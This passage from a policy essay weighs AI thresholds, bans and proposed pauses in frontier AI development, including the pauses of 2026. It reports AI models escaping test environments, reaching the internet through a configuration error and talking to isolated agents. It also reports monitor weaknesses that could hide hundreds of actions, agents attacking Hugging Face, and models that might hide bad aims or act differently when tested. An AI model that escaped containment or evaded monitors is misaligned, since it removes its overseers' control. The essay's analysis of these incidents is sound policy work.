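Thresholds are a practical form of the blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues wanted. A company or government decides in advance which safeguards to require if a model reaches a certain level of danger. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many with commitments of this kind. Setting thresholds lets people agree on a response while they still disagree about when, or whether, anyone will need it.

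The simplest thresholds use computing power, which regulators can calculate before a model exists. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By the 6 × N × D rule, Chinchilla's training took

6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^23

so the EU's line is about 17 times higher. Bommasani and colleagues objected in 2024 that there was "no solid evidence" behind numbers like these.

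Such a threshold also becomes less meaningful with time. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing power to get the same performance. A model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would then take about 3.7 × 10^23 in three years, which is far below the threshold and less than Chinchilla took. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer when someone uses it, which adds nothing to the training total.

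*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) helps explain the problem here. People often make good decisions using simplifications they know to be false, as engineers do when they ignore air resistance. This is safe if they know roughly how large the error is and where the simplification stops working. Using computing power to measure danger is also a simplification, but nobody knows how large its error is. It may still be good enough for deciding who fills in a form, but it is a poor basis for deciding which models a company may release.

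A threshold based on what a model can do would be closer to the concern, but researchers may not be able to measure that. Suppose a law required extra safeguards once AI doubled a beginner's chance of success at dangerous laboratory work. The biology trial of mid-2025 models estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by between 0.74 and 2.62, so even after months of work, a regulator couldn't have said whether those models had crossed the threshold. With a threshold set at a 40-hour time horizon, the result would have depended on the scoring rule. GPT-5.6 Sol was well below it when METR counted cheating as failure, and well above it under either of the other rules.

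Developers have partly dealt with this by taking precautions when they can't rule out a danger. In 2025, several released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. This precautionary rule is fairly good because a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards has to produce better evidence of safety. As models improve, however, tests may be unable to rule out any danger, and every new model would then trigger the strictest duties.

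The other weakness is that companies write these rules for themselves. The United Nations panel points out that developers set their own thresholds, without standard tests or outside verification. Developers can also change the rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge. A law would be harder to abandon under commercial pressure, but also harder to correct if its threshold measured the wrong thing. It would therefore need a regular review like the one in the ozone treaty.

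### Bans

The bans in the EU's AI Act needed rather little science, even though bans are the strictest rules. Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited uses of AI such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet, and inferring workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers judged these practices wrong or too intrusive, and no experiment on neural networks would have changed that judgement. The EU has since added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate images made without consent, which apply from December 2026. The harm from both is already well documented.

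Banning a dangerous ability that no system has yet shown is much harder. Lawmakers would have to define the ability, decide what would count as evidence of it, and weigh a harm that has never happened against benefits people would have to give up. Bengio and colleagues note that proposed red lines, which are limits developers must never cross, are hard to agree on and enforce. To enforce a ban on building any system that could escape human control, inspectors would have to recognise such a system before anyone had trained it, which they could do only with a mature science of AI.

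## Slowing AI development to give research more time

If a government can't yet tell in advance which AI systems will be dangerous, it could slow the development of all the most capable ones to give researchers more time to learn the warning signs. People who favour this disagree about how much time researchers need and what should end the delay.

### One year, ten years or several decades

Amodei asks for the least time. In his 2025 essay on interpretability, he argued that limiting China's access to advanced chips could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could spend part of it making sure an "MRI for AI" worked before they built very powerful systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, he wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want companies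 to stop training.

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take many years "as opposed to just a single year".

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Even training a copy of Chinchilla, a 2022 model that took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, would need approval.

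OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects methods for checking alignment to get worse as models become more aware of being tested. He also thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in training as soon as 2027.

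| Proposal | Time gained | What would end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | One or two years | Democratic countries use up the part of their lead they can spare |
| Amodei, 2026 | "An extra year or two" | No single test, though evaluators would check each company's safeguards |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | About ten years, or longer if necessary | Researchers solve alignment |
| Scher and colleagues | Potentially decades | People can build superintelligence safely |
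| Pachocki | Not fixed | Researchers reach a milestone in monitoring AI |

A delay of fixed length ends whether or not the science is ready. In 2025 Amodei thought a "country of geniuses" in AI form could exist by 2026 or 2027, and he bet that a reliable scan would arrive within 5 to 10 years. A two-year delay would move the first forecast to 2028 or 2029, still before 2030, the start of his range for the scan. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI.

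Delays that end on a condition avoid this problem, but somebody has to decide when the condition is met. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. Specialists took about 14 years to agree that smoking causes lung cancer, even though they could count the deaths. AI experts would find it harder to agree that a system nobody has built will be safe. If governments treated a few sceptics as proof that there was no consensus, the condition could also keep the ban in place long after most experts were satisfied.

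Pachocki's milestone sounds easier to reach. He suggests a successor to the monitors that now read models' written reasoning. But *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that he hasn't specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

Perplexity may also be a poor basis for a limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 3 hours for GPT-5, and a limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that increase.

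### How much time a pause buys

Pausing one part of AI development can delay advanced AI by much less time than the pause lasts. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model of AI progress, this pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run will start with better ones.

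In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI able to automate all AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up.

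These are median results from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland's group wants a longer slowdown than Amodei does. The estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait also assumes that companies would start in January 2027 and apply the wait to every small improvement. Still, waiting periods provide more time than a single pause because they slow each round of AI helping to build better AI.

Governments would need stronger measures to gain a year or more. Lifland favours limiting how much computing power companies can use for AI research. Kokotajlo suggests one version, in which companies must reserve 80% of their computing power for customers, leaving only 20% for research and development.

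### What researchers could do with the time

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because models then were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would do with the extra time, including more interpretability research, better alignment training and longer testing.

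Much of this work needs no new frontier model. Researchers can trace circuits in a model that already exists, plant flaws in copies of it or repeat an experiment that gave a surprising result. A slowdown would also make their findings last longer. If the best models' time horizon doubled once a year instead of every four months, then during an eight-month study it would grow by a factor of

2^(8 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.6

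instead of 4, so the published result would describe something much closer to the models in use.

Researchers who study how abilities form do need to train new models, but these can be small. One of the Pythia models used to study induction heads has 410 million parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took

6 × 410 million × 300 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10^20 operations

This is less than a tenth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. But they would also restrict research into better AI algorithms. They want these restrictions to be as narrow as possible, but regulators would still have to decide whether to allow a result like μP, which both advances the theory of training and makes large models cheaper to train.

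Researchers can answer some questions only by studying stronger models. Under a freeze, they could not test whether an explanation of today's models also predicts the behaviour of the next generation. A successful prediction of this kind is among the best evidence that they have understood something general. They also could not observe any dangers that appear only in more capable models.

Plan A allows for this by letting AI improve slowly until the mid-2030s, then pausing when it matches the best human experts. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve alignment in a few years.

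Scher and colleagues would stop earlier, before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, because they think such a system could quickly lead to superintelligence. The two plans differ on whether building AI researchers is more dangerous than doing without them. One difficulty with Plan A is that people would have to establish that the AI researchers were trustworthy before those researchers had finished the science. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

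He gives several reasons why a few months wouldn't be enough. A clever model with bad aims might hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers couldn't rely on fixing faults as they appeared. They might also have to stop and redo some training runs several times on the way to superintelligence, and some safety measures would make each run longer.

### Chips and algorithms during a delay

If factories kept making chips during a delay, a company that later broke the agreement could develop AI faster than before. Kokotajlo estimates that it could have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as it would have had without the delay.

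Better algorithms would add to this. Suppose the supply of chips doubles each year, and the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls to a third. After two years, the chips could do the work of

2² × 3² = 36

times as many of today's chips running today's algorithms. The science would have gained two years, but if the agreement then collapsed, researchers might have much less warning of each new ability than they have now.

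Plan A proposes that countries destroy any data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down. This would remove the chips but not the algorithms people had already learned. Plan A would also make companies publish their research, which would help safety researchers but would let anyone who might cheat start from the best known methods. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly because better algorithms could keep making AI more capable even if training runs stayed small. They admit that advances in AI could still undermine their agreement.

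### The pauses of 2026

In July, AI company employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei's September essay links to. The pauses that followed were short, and the companies chose when to end them.

OpenAI announced a slowdown on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and moved resources to safety work. For two weeks, it stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

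The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says the agents found ways to escape, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with agents that should have been isolated from them. OpenAI did not find an easy route to the internet that would also have let agents hide their activity from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

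The exercise also uncovered a security flaw in Brotli, a tool that many websites use to compress data. Its developers had fixed the underlying bug in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not yet released the fix. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

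The most recent delay is Anthropic's, which will last until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic announced the delay after raising $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

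OpenAI's account shows that even 11 days can be useful if a company spends them attacking its own defences. But nearly everything OpenAI describes learning in that time concerned software and containment. A company can find an open network connection in an afternoon, but learning why a model tries to use it could take years of research. The 2026 pauses are therefore good evidence that companies can briefly stop training and restart it, but very weak evidence about how much scientific understanding a longer slowdown would produce.

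### Rivals who might not slow down

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Companies could agree to slow down together, but Amodei warns that some forms of cooperation are legally difficult without government support.

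The same problem arises between countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. On these figures, the United States' lead is too short for it to take Amodei's extra year or two alone. He hopes to lengthen the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and by making American models harder to steal or copy.

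Kokotajlo thinks the American lead over China matters less than it seems. He argues that Chinese companies make much of their progress by building on American work, so slowing American research would slow them too. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to avoid falling behind.

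An agreement would also need inspections that both sides trusted. Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres, which countries could declare to each other, and that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. This concentration of computing power makes AI easier to monitor than research that fits in a small laboratory, but inspectors might still miss people working on algorithms with a few chips.

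For now, neither the US nor the Chinese government wants a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China and protect an American monopoly. The two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't slow AI development.

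Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. Amodei's answer would separate two objections that are often confused. Someone who worries only about China should welcome a pause that China joined, while someone who thinks a pause would sacrifice too much should still oppose it.

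### The cost of waiting

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei believes AI could lead to cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If it does, many people who could otherwise have lived would die during a long delay.

Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. A ten-year delay would then cost 60 million lives. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than

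60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it removed more than a quarter of the 3% risk that the median AI expert gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament. If the risk is 0.38%, as the forecasters with excellent records estimated, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk entirely. These calculations count only people alive now. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

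Under all these proposals, people could keep using existing AI. Kokotajlo thinks that even if today's systems never improved, they would change society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. In Plan A, the economy still roughly doubles every year. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor. People would give up more under the MIRI agreement because it stops AI from improving at an earlier stage. Scher and colleagues accept that America would also give up its lead, and that the agreement would expose some confidential information to inspectors and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

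### Whether slow adoption already provides the time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody needs to create extra time, because they expect people and organisations to take decades to change how they work, however quickly AI methods improve. They distinguish this change from inventing a method and from building useful products with it. Factories took about 40 years after the first power stations to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Hospitals and banks have further reasons to adopt AI slowly, since their mistakes can be serious and regulators watch them closely.

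If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, researchers can study each use of AI as it spreads, and regulators can correct mistakes before most people depend on it. They would therefore focus on making society more resilient, for example by improving computer security. A slowdown that concentrated AI in a few approved companies could make society more fragile, because a single failure would affect more people.

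This argument is convincing for dangers that arise through ordinary use. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt an AI system has ten years to notice that it gives bad advice. The argument is much less convincing for dangers that arise inside AI companies, which adopt their own models as soon as they can. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, so they could do damage without any customer adopting them. Slow adoption also doesn't delay AI that automates AI research, because the companies that build it would be its first users.

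Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that AI research has its own bottlenecks, and that better defences would limit what escaped agents could do. Both points have some support, since METR still finds AI's judgement weak and people stopped the Hugging Face attack before it caused serious harm. But both depend on how capable AI is and how good the defences are, and either could change long before most hospitals and banks finish adopting today's models.
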